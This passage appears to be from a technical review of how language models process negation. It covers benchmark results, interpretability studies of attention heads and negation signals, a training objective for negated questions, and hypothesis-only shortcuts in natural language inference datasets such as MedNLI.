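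The task amounts to spotting one of three words, but the models had only ten worked examples and no instructions, so they had to infer the task as well as do it. They scored about the same (64.5% and 65.1%) when they had to give the opposite of a word such as "old", which suggests that inferring the task was part of the difficulty.

For scope, the researchers marked the cue in advance. When the models had to copy out the scope, Qwen3 scored 76% and GPT-J scored 56.9%, barely above the baseline of 55.7%. When they had to put brackets around the scope, Qwen3 scored 69.8% and GPT-J 22.6%. When they had to label each token 1 if it was inside the scope and 0 if it wasn't, neither model got any sentence right. The labeling result is weak evidence that the models don't know where a negation ends, since writing a long row of zeros and ones also requires careful counting. The scope results are also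 weak evidence about the larger models in the tests above.

### Instructions that say what not to do

An instruction such as "do not mention the diagnosis" poses a similar problem to a negated question, because it names the very thing that the model should avoid. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, drew 40,000 outputs from Qwen2.5 7B in response to 2,500 prompts that forbade it to use a particular word. He estimated how likely the model was to use that word anyway, and fitted a curve for the chance $p$ that it would break the rule:

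$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

Here $P_0$ is the model's own probability of producing the word. On the curve, the violation rate is about 5% when $P_0$ is near 0, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is near 1. This fits the pattern that Yoon and colleagues found in questions, where the most likely answers were the hardest to change. Among prompts with similar values of $P_0$, Rana found that the instruction lowered the word's probability much less in failures than in successes. In failures where $P_0$ was low, the instruction made the word more likely.

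Most prohibitions of this kind do work, however. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. When models weren't given the rule, 25–34% of descriptions, depending on the model, happened to avoid the forbidden words. With the rule and with reasoning switched off, 72.2% did, and the share was higher with reasoning on. Constraining generation directly worked better still, with Gemma 3 4B complying in up to 98.5% of cases.

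Models that control robots can do much worse. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) used tasks with explicit exclusions to test models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One model, π0.5, succeeded in 2.60% of the benchmark's negated tasks. After extra training, it succeeded in 88.45%, without getting worse at ordinary instructions. Such a large improvement suggests that this kind of system can learn to follow exclusions and that the original model had seen few of them in training.

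### Prohibitions as moral judgments

A widely quoted figure on negation and prohibitions comes from *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), which audited 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. The models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models with 1–4 billion parameters. In one dilemma, a poor repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or, in a separate run, "He should not rob the store".

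The audit counts a model as endorsing an action if it agrees with a statement that the action should be taken or disagrees with a statement that it should not. The four small models endorsed the action 24% of the time when the statement said "should" and 77% when it said "should not". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites the 77% as the rate at which open models endorse prohibited actions.

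The audit supports a much weaker claim. If 24% of the small models' answers agreed with "should", then 76% disagreed, about the same as the 77% that disagreed with "should not". A model that ignored "not" would behave like this, but so would one that tends to answer "disagree", so the result doesn't show that the models approve of robbery.

Elkins and Chun also had people read a sample of 198 responses. The readers rejected 39 of the 102 that the agree-or-disagree measure had counted as endorsements. In 25 cases the model's own explanation opposed the action. The answer format may have contributed, because it required a decision before any reasoning. In 13% of the sampled responses, the reasons contradicted the decision. Based on the human readings, adjusted for how the sample was drawn, the rate of genuine endorsement was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not".

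Larger models also shifted, but less. On the agree-or-disagree measure, endorsement rose from 25% to 34% among the American commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% among the Chinese ones. Some change could be reasonable, since a person who thinks an action is permissible but not required can reject both statements, but the readers found only one response that took this position.

Elkins and Chun point out that the models in their audit judged proposals rather than following orders. The audit therefore doesn't measure how often a model would disobey an instruction such as "do not prescribe this drug".

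### What prompt wording can repair

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. *This is not a Disimprovement* (Barreto and Jana, 2025) asked five older models whether each of about 90,000 everyday statements was true or false, then repeated the test with a warning to pay attention to negation or with an assigned role, such as an expert in negation.

The largest gain in overall accuracy was 3.17 points, for IBM's Granite 3.0 2B, which went from 57.8% to 60.9%. Qwen2.5 14B went from 66.9% to 68.6% with its best prompt. Qwen1.5 1.8B got worse with every prompt, and the other two models, FLAN-T5 Base and GPT-2 Large, stayed near 50%. Moving the warning to the other side of the question changed the accuracy of the Qwen1.5 models by about two points, so a three-point gain isn't much larger than the effect of rearranging a prompt.

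Gains were larger on statements made nonsensical by an unrelated word. A warning that listed "not", "no" and "never" raised Granite's accuracy on these statements from 7.2% to 32.4%, but Granite still got about two thirds of them wrong, even though each question had only two possible answers. The same warning raised Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on these statements from 19.3% to 30.0%, but its overall accuracy fell slightly, so it must have done worse on other statements.

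The effect of a warning also depends on the model. Truong and colleagues found that InstructGPT's accuracy at telling synonyms from antonyms rose from 69% to 78% with a warning, but it did little for models without instruction tuning. When they stated the relevant fact first, as in "Baseball is a type of sport. Baseball isn't a type of ...", the models in their main tests gave the wrong answer more often, apparently because they copied it from the previous sentence. A user who tries to help by first stating what the answer isn't may run into the same problem.

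Letting a model reason before it answers seems to help more than a warning does. Elkins and Chun scored each model from 0 to 1 by how much its endorsement rate varied across four phrasings of a dilemma. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons first scored 0.20, compared with 0.47 for the version that doesn't. But Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues found in *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation* that dozens of earlier models still made mistakes with negated words while reasoning step by step.

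Users can also remove the ambiguity by asking "Is it false that ...?" instead of "Is it not true that ...?". This recovers much of the accuracy lost to "not", but models still lose some accuracy with any form of negation. Elkins and Chun suggest asking both the positive and the negative version and sending the case to a person if the answers conflict. They haven't tested this, and it would miss cases where the two answers agree but are both wrong.

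## What happens inside a model when it reads "not"

When a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", the "not" may have had no effect, or it may have made other cities more likely, but not enough to change the answer. Tests of the model's output can't distinguish these cases because the answer is the same in both. Researchers can distinguish them in open models by recording the numbers the model computes at each step, changing some of them and seeing what happens to the answer.

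A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists in layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer adds to every token's list in two steps. First, many attention heads run in parallel, each adding information from its own selection of tokens. Then a feed-forward network adds numbers computed from the token's own list. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into scores, called logits, for the possible next words. For "not" to change the answer, information about it has to reach the last token's list and outweigh the information already there.

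### Scores that move while the answer stays wrong

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on 648 pairs of short prompts. A typical pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The researchers chose a right answer for each prompt, such as "frog" for the first and "dog" for the second, and marked a model correct if it gave the right answer a higher logit than the other word. Guessing would score 50%. All six were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

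They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" moved the balance between the two words in the right direction by any amount.

| Model | Correct with "indeed" | Correct with "not" | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
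| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

An invented example shows how a model can be sensitive and wrong at once. Suppose that after "A drug that is indeed an antibiotic is", the logit for "penicillin" is 14 and the logit for "aspirin" is 9. With "not" in place of "indeed", they become 12 and 11. The ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the difference between the logits:

$$\frac{p_{\text{penicillin}}}{p_{\text{aspirin}}} = e^{\,z_{\text{penicillin}} - z_{\text{aspirin}}}$$

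Penicillin is $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as aspirin with "indeed", but only $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely with "not". The negation removes most of penicillin's lead, so the pair counts towards sensitivity, but the model still answers "penicillin".

Sensitivity is an easy test to pass because a shift of any size counts. To check that the shift wasn't an accident, Zhou and colleagues drew random answer words 500 times, and the random words almost never shifted as far on average as the real answers (p < 0.002). That ties the shift to the chosen answers, but a model could pass without working out what "not an antibiotic" means if "not" simply weakened the link between "antibiotic" and "penicillin".

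The models still scored only 53–64% with "not" when the researchers averaged over several right and wrong answers for each prompt, so the low accuracy doesn't come from an unlucky choice of words either. Scores near 50% could come from guessing, but OLMo 2's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then recovered and levelled off. Guessing wouldn't explain that fall, so the researchers think a bias towards the affirmative answer formed early.

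### Suppression and construction

"Not" favours no answer on its own, so a model has to combine it with the word it negates. By contrast, in a prompt about which country the Colosseum is in, "Colosseum" and "country" each make "Italy" more likely on their own, and the model can add up their effects.

Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model might do this. Under suppression, the model raises the scores of words for drugs in general, then lowers the scores of the antibiotics among them. Under construction, it builds a representation of "not an antibiotic" and uses this to raise the scores of words that fit, such as painkillers. Suppression does not require the model to represent the alternatives, because they have the highest scores once those of the antibiotics are lowered. Earlier studies of model internals had favoured suppression because they found attention heads that lower the scores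 of the words they attend to.

A model could do both, and the researchers looked for signs of each in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Mistral 7B.

### The path from "not" to the answer

As a first step, attention in the early layers copies information about "not" to the position of the negated word, so the list of numbers for "amphibian" depends on whether "not" came before it. By layer 4, a simple classifier that saw only the numbers at that position could tell the "not" prompts from the "indeed" prompts almost perfectly. This shows that the information is there, though it doesn't show that the model uses it.

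To find out which layers the model uses for negation, the researchers used patching. They ran the model on both prompts of a pair, copied the attention output of a few layers from the "indeed" run into the "not" run, and let the model finish. If a right answer became wrong, those layers probably carried the negation. But the copied output also contains evidence for "frog", which might be what changed the answer.

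Their other method, attention sink ablation, avoids this problem because it copies nothing. When a head has no useful information to move, it tends to attend to the first token of the text, a start marker with no meaning. On these prompts, between 64% and 80% of the last token's attention went to the start marker and to the last token itself. The researchers disabled heads by allowing them to attend to only those two positions. A disabled head can't bring in anything from the rest of the sentence, but the model otherwise runs as usual and stays fairly close to its normal state.

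Both methods pointed to the middle layers of the model. In Llama, disabling attention around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, so the combined meaning of "not" and "amphibian" seems to reach the last token there.

The researchers then examined the attention outputs in these layers with the logit lens, which converts numbers from the middle of a model directly into scores for words. For "not gas", the attention outputs raised the score of "solid". For "not in Asia" they raised "America", and for "not located near the ocean" they raised "inland". A language model checked the ten highest-scoring words in each middle layer and found at least one related to the negated phrase for more than 80% of prompts. For more than 30% of prompts, it found suppressed words related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". Both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14.

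Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms and rely more on construction. The second claim is less certain than the first. Their check is lenient, since it requires only one fitting word among ten in any of several layers. They describe running it only on the negated prompts, so it's unclear how often "solid" would turn up without a "not". Words that fit "not gas" may also be easier to recognise than words it rules out.

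In the last step, feed-forward networks in roughly layers 17 to 25 raise the scores of matching answers. The researchers inspected about 50 components for each of 20 prompts and could interpret only 13, across eight prompts. One of these, active after "Here is a list of operating systems that are not open source:", raised the scores of "Windows" and ".exe".

### Late attention that restores the old answer

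In the same experiment, disabling attention around layer 17 of Llama raised accuracy on negated prompts. The researchers call the attention heads that lower accuracy "shortcut heads". These heads seem to respond to the association between "amphibian" and "frog" even when "not" comes between them, so they add support for "frog" after the middle layers have reduced it.

To measure the effect, the researchers disabled the last token's attention in every layer from a chosen one onward. They tried every starting layer and reported the best.

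| Model | Correct with "not" | After the ablation | Best starting layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

The gains ranged from 8 to 21 points, and accuracy on the "indeed" prompts stayed close to normal. Choosing the best layer on the same prompts probably inflates the gains a little. More importantly, the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, compared with half for random guessing. If late attention were the whole problem, removing it should have brought accuracy much closer to the 92–97% on the "indeed" prompts.

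### A shared signal at the last token

Yoon and colleagues, whose benchmark showed how often models repeat an answer like "Madrid", give a different explanation. They studied four instruction-tuned models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, and began with cases where the model switched to a suitable answer such as "Paris".

The main measure is the gap between the log-probabilities of "Paris" and "Madrid", which "not" widens in favour of "Paris". The score for an intervention on the negated question is the share of this widening that it undoes, from 0% if the gap doesn't change to 100% if it returns to its value for the original question.

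Patching one connection at a time showed that "not" reaches the last token indirectly. Its largest early effect is on the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11 (a score of 15.1%). Those words affect the last token in layers 22 to 25 (21.9%). The direct connection from "not" to the last token scored only 1.3%.

At the last token, the change that "not" produces is similar from one question to the next, whatever the answer. In layer 22, individual changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with the mean change. Yoon and colleagues call this shared direction the negation signal. If $h$ is the last token's list of numbers for a negated question and $d$ is the average change that "not" produces, they remove the signal by computing

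$$h' = h - \beta d$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the removal. In Gemma 3 12B, this often brought the original answer back.

After the signal arrives, three things change in the later layers. Some heads that normally retrieve the answer attend less to "Spain", the word that determines it. Other heads attend more to the words that specify the type of answer, which helps keep the answer a city. Certain neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, favour particular substitutes, such as "Paris" among capitals.

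The researchers tested these parts by resetting them to their values from the original question while leaving the "not" in the prompt. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B, with randomly chosen parts for comparison.

| Intervention | Effect of "not" undone | Same for random parts | Original answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | | 4.6% |
| Remove the negation signal at layer 24 | 24.6% | | 41.8% |
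| Reset 5 heads | 21.4% | 2.1% | 37.4% |
| Reset 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% | 43.6% |
| Reset both | 35.2% | 2.2% | 56.3% |

A test in the opposite direction gave a consistent result. When the researchers removed the signal, the original answer returned in 56.6% of a smaller set of factual questions. When they then gave the chosen heads and neurons the values they normally have under negation, it returned in only 17.4%.

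The evidence is less consistent across models. Removing the signal made the original answer return more often in Gemma 3 4B (40.1%, up from 13.8%) and Qwen3.5 9B (11.6%, up from 1.1%), but made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B (19.6% and 19.7%). The choice of layer explains part of this. The Llama test used layer 24, but the signal mattered most in that model at layer 13, and removing it at layer 14 in a separate test undid 21% of the effect of "not". In Qwen, removing it at layer 16 undid only 5%.

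Describing the neurons as promoting a substitute can also mislead, because they help "Paris" overtake "Madrid" largely by making "Madrid" less likely. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to "not", the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26, and that of the substitute fell by 1.06.

#### Why the correction falls short

When the model fails to change its answer, the same mechanism is active but weaker. In Gemma 3 12B, one retrieval head's attention to "Spain" and similar words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model switched answers, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it didn't. Yoon and colleagues then strengthened the correction on 606 questions where the model had repeated its answer. Doubling the neurons' response reduced the share of repeated answers from 100% to 58.6%. Blocking what five retrieval heads retrieved from words like "Spain" reduced it only to 94.9%, and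 doing both reduced it to 57.6%.

On this account, the model weakens whatever answer it was about to give and strengthens a favourite, without first identifying Madrid as the answer and then ruling it out. That would explain why models do worse on answers they are sure of, and why a model that favours "Paris" fails on France. But if strong retrieval made the correction fail, the retrieval heads should support the original answer more in failures than in successes, and the researchers did not find this in any of the four models.

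### Whether the two accounts conflict

In both accounts, "not" first combines with other words in the question and reaches the last token in the middle layers. The model then makes one answer less likely and others more likely. According to both, a model that answers wrongly has usually still registered the "not". *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, describes much the same route, in which negation merges into the words for the relation and then reduces attention to the subject.

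The two teams disagree about why the model still gives the old answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to separate heads that work against negation, and Yoon and colleagues to a correction that is too weak. Their methods may explain much of the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues ranked heads by how much their attention changed when "not" appeared. This ranking would miss a shortcut head that supports "frog" with or without "not", because its attention would barely change. Such heads may be part of what the correction has to overcome, in which case Zhou and colleagues measured the heads that favor the old answer and Yoon and colleagues measured the correction against them.

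The difference in prompts may explain why one team found representations of the negated phrase and the other found default answers. "Not a gas" has natural opposites, so a model can build a useful representation of it, but "not the capital of Spain" applies to every other place on Earth, so a model can do little except fall back on a familiar city.

Zhou and colleagues used base models, partly to avoid the effects of instruction training, while Yoon and colleagues used instruction-trained models. The closest comparison is Llama 3.1 8B, which Zhou's team studied in its base form and Yoon's team in its instruction-trained form. The attention that matters for negation is around layer 14 in the base model, and the signal is strongest at layer 13 in the instruction-trained one. This suggests that instruction training leaves negation processing in roughly the same layers, though one pair of models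 can't settle it. Disabling late attention on the questions that Yoon and colleagues' models failed would directly test whether shortcut heads contribute to those failures.

Negation also seems much easier when no familiar answer competes with it. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Qwen3 8B read three statements, some of them negated, and decided whether a claim such as "John visited PlaceA" was true, false or undetermined. It was right 98.9% of the time, with no association between John and PlaceA to interfere.

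### Instructions that name a forbidden word

Rana measured how often Qwen2.5 7B disobeys instructions such as "do not use the word Paris", then traced the instruction's effect through the model's 28 layers. Among prompts on which the model was almost certain to use the word without the instruction, the word's probability without it was 0.93 or 0.94 whether or not the model later obeyed. With the instruction, the probability fell to 0.22 when the model obeyed and only to 0.86 when it didn't. The obeyed and disobeyed cases separated in layers 22 to 27.

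In those layers, feed-forward networks raised the forbidden word's logit and attention lowered it. In the last layer, feed-forward networks raised it by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Late attention helps the negation here, unlike the shortcut heads, which again suggests that the results depend on the type of prompt. Rana also tested whether failures happen when the model attends more to "Paris" than to "Do not", but it did so in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

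Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report that telling a model not to mention a word can make that word more likely, and trace this to a small set of attention heads in the middle layers. One of their tests compares the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of other text, so some of the effect may come simply from having just read the word. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) controls for this by including concepts that the prompt mentions plainly. A concept that a model was told to suppress was easier to detect in its activations than one the prompt never mentioned, but harder to detect than one mentioned plainly, so "not" removes part of the effect of naming a concept.

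### Evidence from GPT-2

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model from 2019, that process negation. Patching on pairs built around "can" and "cannot" pointed to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of 12, again in the middle of the model. On a separate set of 360 natural sentence pairs, disabling these heads changed the average score only slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, and in the opposite direction.

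Their failure rates, which reach 100% for sentences about capitals, don't show that GPT-2 Small is poor at negation. The score is the log-probability of a target word after the affirmative text minus its log-probability after the negated text, and they count a positive score as a failure. But a model should give "France" a lower probability after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", and that produces a positive score. By the sensitivity measure that Zhou and colleagues use, most of these failures would be successes. GPT-2 Small may well be poor at negation, and in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues found it close to random guessing on artificial logic tests.

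### Training a stronger correction

If the correction fails because it is too weak for confident answers, training could strengthen it in proportion to confidence. Yoon and colleagues built a training objective on this idea, called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. For each pair, they take the model's logits for the original question $x$ and the negated question $x^{\text{neg}}$, and extend the change between them:

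$$\tilde{z}(\beta) = z(x) + \beta\,[\,z(x^{\text{neg}}) - z(x)\,], \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the model's own response to the negated question. A larger $\beta$ amplifies the effect of "not". The researchers use the smallest $\beta$ at which some other token beats the original answer by a margin $m$, where $m$ is the original answer's lead over the runner-up before negation. They cap $\beta$ at 20.

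In the penicillin example, penicillin led by 5 before negation, so aspirin must lead by 5 after it. "Not" lowered penicillin's logit by 2 and raised aspirin's by 2, so the target logits are $14 - 2\beta$ and $9 + 2\beta$. Aspirin leads by 5 when $4\beta - 5 = 5$, which gives $\beta = 2.5$ and target logits of 9 and 14. If penicillin had led by only 3 and "not" had shifted the logits by the same amounts, $\beta$ would have been 1.5.

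The target logits become a probability distribution $\tilde{p}$ over the first token of the answer, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x^{\text{neg}}) \,\|\, \tilde{p}\big)\right] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the distribution of the model being trained, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far it is from the target. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}$ penalises changes to the model's answers on ordinary questions, with weight $\lambda = 4$. The objective amplifies the model's own preference among substitutes rather than specifying which one to give.

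The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs of general-fact questions and compared the result with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a specific substitute, unlikelihood training penalises the original answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer a substitute to the original. The "other sources" are five question sets that the model didn't train on. Diversity is 100% minus the most common answer's share of all answers.

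| Method | Answers changed, general facts | Answers changed, other sources | Right kind of answer, other sources | Diversity, other sources | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.04% |
| Confidence-adaptive | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.68% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 76.98% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 77.95% |
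| DPO | 100% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.36% |

The standard methods change more answers, but each has a serious flaw. Unlikelihood and DPO often produce answers of the wrong kind, and supervised fine-tuning makes the model rely on a few stock replies. The confidence-adaptive objective avoids both problems. It lowers scores on the four general tests by only 0.36 points on average, with the largest drop on maths word problems (89.9% to 89.2%). Accuracy on the original questions held steady. Yoon and colleagues say that it harms general abilities less than the standard methods do, which is true of supervised fine-tuning and DPO but not of unlikelihood training.

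The new objective reduces the favourite-answer problem but doesn't eliminate it. When the original answer was also the model's favourite under negation, supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while the new objective raised it to 40.2%. When the two answers differed, the new objective raised the share from 53.2% to 67.1%. These shares are all well below the 85% and 96.6% in the table, so the researchers must have weighted the question sets differently in the two analyses.

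A model can score well on these tests by switching to another answer of the right kind, whether or not the new answer is true. For "What is not the capital of Spain?" that hardly matters, because almost any other city is correct. But a question such as "Which of these drugs is the patient not taking?" has few right answers, and a model that has learned to abandon its first choice could still name a drug the patient takes.

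## Negation and contradiction in natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) tests negation more strictly than a question like "What is not the capital of Spain?". Each pair of sentences has one correct label, so a model can't pass just by giving any answer other than its first choice.

NLI classifiers learn from hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs that people wrote for the purpose, and in those pairs a "no" in the hypothesis is a strong sign that the label is "contradiction". A classifier can score well by learning such signs without comparing the two sentences.

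### What makes two sentences contradict

*Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) counts two sentences as contradictory when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. Under the strict logical definition, two sentences are contradictory only if no possible situation makes both true. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" contradict each other by the looser definition but not by the strict one, since each could have sold the other a boat.

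Two sentences contradict each other only if they are about the same event. "The March X-ray shows a fracture" and "The June X-ray shows no fracture" don't contradict each other, because the bone could have healed between them. Writers often leave out the dates, so de Marneffe and colleagues assume that matching phrases refer to the same thing unless something suggests otherwise. That assumption works for two news stories about one explosion, but it can fail for a patient's record, which may cover ten years and dozens of X-rays.

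Two sentences about the same event can contradict each other in several ways. The table gives an invented medical example of each type, along with that type's share of the 131 contradictions that de Marneffe and colleagues collected from news stories, Wikipedia and other real text.

| Source of the clash | First sentence | Second sentence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The scan shows a fracture. | The scan shows no fracture. | 17.6% |
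| Antonym | The tumour is benign. | The tumour is malignant. | 9.2% |
| Number | The patient takes 5 mg of warfarin a day. | The patient takes 10 mg of warfarin a day. | 29.0% |
| Factive or modal word | The nurse forgot to give the evening dose. | The nurse gave the evening dose. | 6.9% |
| Structure | The infection followed the surgery. | The surgery followed the infection. | 3.1% |
| Other wording | The surgeon found nothing wrong with the implant. | The surgeon blames the implant for the pain. | 21.4% |
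| World knowledge | Surgeons removed the patient's gallbladder in 2015. | Today's scan shows stones in the patient's gallbladder. | 13.0% |

Factive words, such as "forgot to" or "managed to", imply whether something happened. Structural contradictions include role swaps, which are a separate topic.

Negation and antonyms together account for about 27% of the contradictions in the collection, so a test that only inserts "not" covers a minority of real ones. Conflicting numbers are the largest group, partly because later reports update earlier ones, as when a death toll rises. The mix depends on the source, and in a public set of inference problems from the same period, world knowledge accounted for 27.5% of contradictions and numbers for only 8.8%.

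De Marneffe and colleagues considered contradictions based on negation, antonyms or numbers the easy kinds to detect, because software can often find them with word lists and without understanding the whole sentence. Their system still found only 32% of the contradictions in that public set. Of the pairs it flagged, 62% were real contradictions, up from 55% when it did not first check that both sentences described the same event.

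For negation, the two conditions fit into one formula, which comes from *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. Let $m$ be 1 if the premise and the hypothesis describe the same event and 0 if they don't. Let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative sentence and $-1$ for a negated one. Then

$$r = m \cdot p_{\text{premise}} \cdot p_{\text{hypothesis}}$$

and the label is entailment if $r = +1$, contradiction if $r = -1$ and neutral if $r = 0$. "The scan shows no fracture" and "The scan shows a fracture" give $1 \times (-1) \times (+1) = -1$, a contradiction. If both sentences are negated, the two minus signs cancel and the premise entails the hypothesis.

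The formula holds only when the two sentences describe exactly the same thing, so it fails for a pair like "type II diabetes" and "a chronic condition", where one term is more general than the other. It still shows why a classifier needs both sentences. The hypothesis supplies only one of the three factors, and the other two can still produce any label.

### Hints in the hypothesis

The two best-known NLI datasets are the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), with about 570,000 pairs, and MultiNLI, which followed the same method with more varied text. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, one for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, though it should have done little better than guessing. Always choosing the most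 common label would score 34.3% and 35.4%.

The classifier was exploiting annotation artifacts, which are patterns in how the workers wrote their sentences. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Many workers seem to have found that negation was an easy way to write a contradiction, and "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of that label.

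Negation is only part of the explanation, however. None of the five words most closely tied to contradiction appeared in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions or 7.6% of MultiNLI's. The classifier was combining many weak clues. "Sleeping" was a sign of contradiction because it conflicts with any activity in a photo caption, and so was "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were signs of entailment. Long sentences tended to be neutral, because workers added a reason or purpose that the caption didn't mention. Workers may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment.

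In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, a model that saw only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written from scratch. On another dataset, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for models that saw both sentences (80.6%).

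Beating that baseline doesn't always indicate a flaw. Someone who reads only "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes" can reasonably guess that it is true. Poliak and colleagues accept the use of such background knowledge but object when a model learns the habits of a dataset's writers.

To find out how much full NLI models relied on the hints, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. Three leading models of the time scored 92–93% on the easy SNLI pairs and 69–73% on the hard ones, so they clearly benefited from the hints. But their scores on the hard pairs were still about twice what guessing would give, even though the hints in those pairs tend to point to the wrong label, so the models must have learned something about how premise and hypothesis relate.

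### The same hints in physicians' sentences

Physicians wrote the hypotheses for MedNLI, Romanov and Shivade's medical dataset, but they followed the same procedure as the crowd workers. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) trained a hypothesis-only classifier on the dataset. The classifier got 890 of the 1,422 test pairs right (62.6%), compared with 33.3% for guessing. It did best on contradictions, finding 73% of them, and worst on entailments, at 54%.

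Herlihy and Rudinger call the physicians' main habit the "everything is fine" heuristic. To contradict a premise, a physician would negate it ("denies pain", "no history of cancer") or describe a healthy finding ("normal head CT", "normal blood sugars"). Of the pairs that fit this pattern, 83.8% were contradictions. The premises came from the records of intensive care patients, few of whom have normal results for everything. A classifier that learned this pattern would probably do badly in general practice, where "normal heart rhythm" is usually true.

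Physicians' habits in writing entailed and neutral hypotheses left weaker cues to the label. They often wrote an entailed hypothesis by replacing a specific term with a general one, such as "clindamycin" with "antibiotic", and a neutral one by guessing at a cause, such as a drug overdose for a confused patient.

Giving the classifier the premise as well lowered its score from 63% to 51%. The classifier treats text mainly as a collection of words, so it couldn't relate one sentence to the other, and the extra words apparently only interfered. Herlihy and Rudinger also used a filtering program to separate out the pairs that are easy for simple classifiers. On the difficult pairs that remained, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 40%, barely above the 37% from always choosing the most common label.

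The same habit exists in other languages. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most closely tied to contradiction were all negation words in the pairs that lay people wrote, but only one of the top three was a negation word in the pairs that experts wrote. The experts also followed a different procedure, which may matter as much as their expertise, since MedNLI's writers were experts too.

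### A classifier that looks for one word

A toy classifier illustrates the shortcut by labeling a hypothesis "contradiction" if it contains "no", "not" or "never" and "entailment" otherwise, without using the premise.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Toy classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan shows a fracture. | The scan does not show a broken bone. | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| The scan shows a fracture. | The scan shows a broken bone. | Entailment | Entailment |
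| The scan shows no fracture. | The scan does not show a broken bone. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| The scan shows no fracture. | The scan shows a broken bone. | Contradiction | Entailment |
| The scan shows a fracture. | The patient does not have diabetes. | Neutral | Contradiction |
| The tumour is benign. | The tumour is malignant. | Contradiction | Entailment |

The classifier gets the first two rows right and the other four wrong. It succeeds when the premise is affirmative and the hypothesis negates it. Many crowd workers wrote their contradictions this way.

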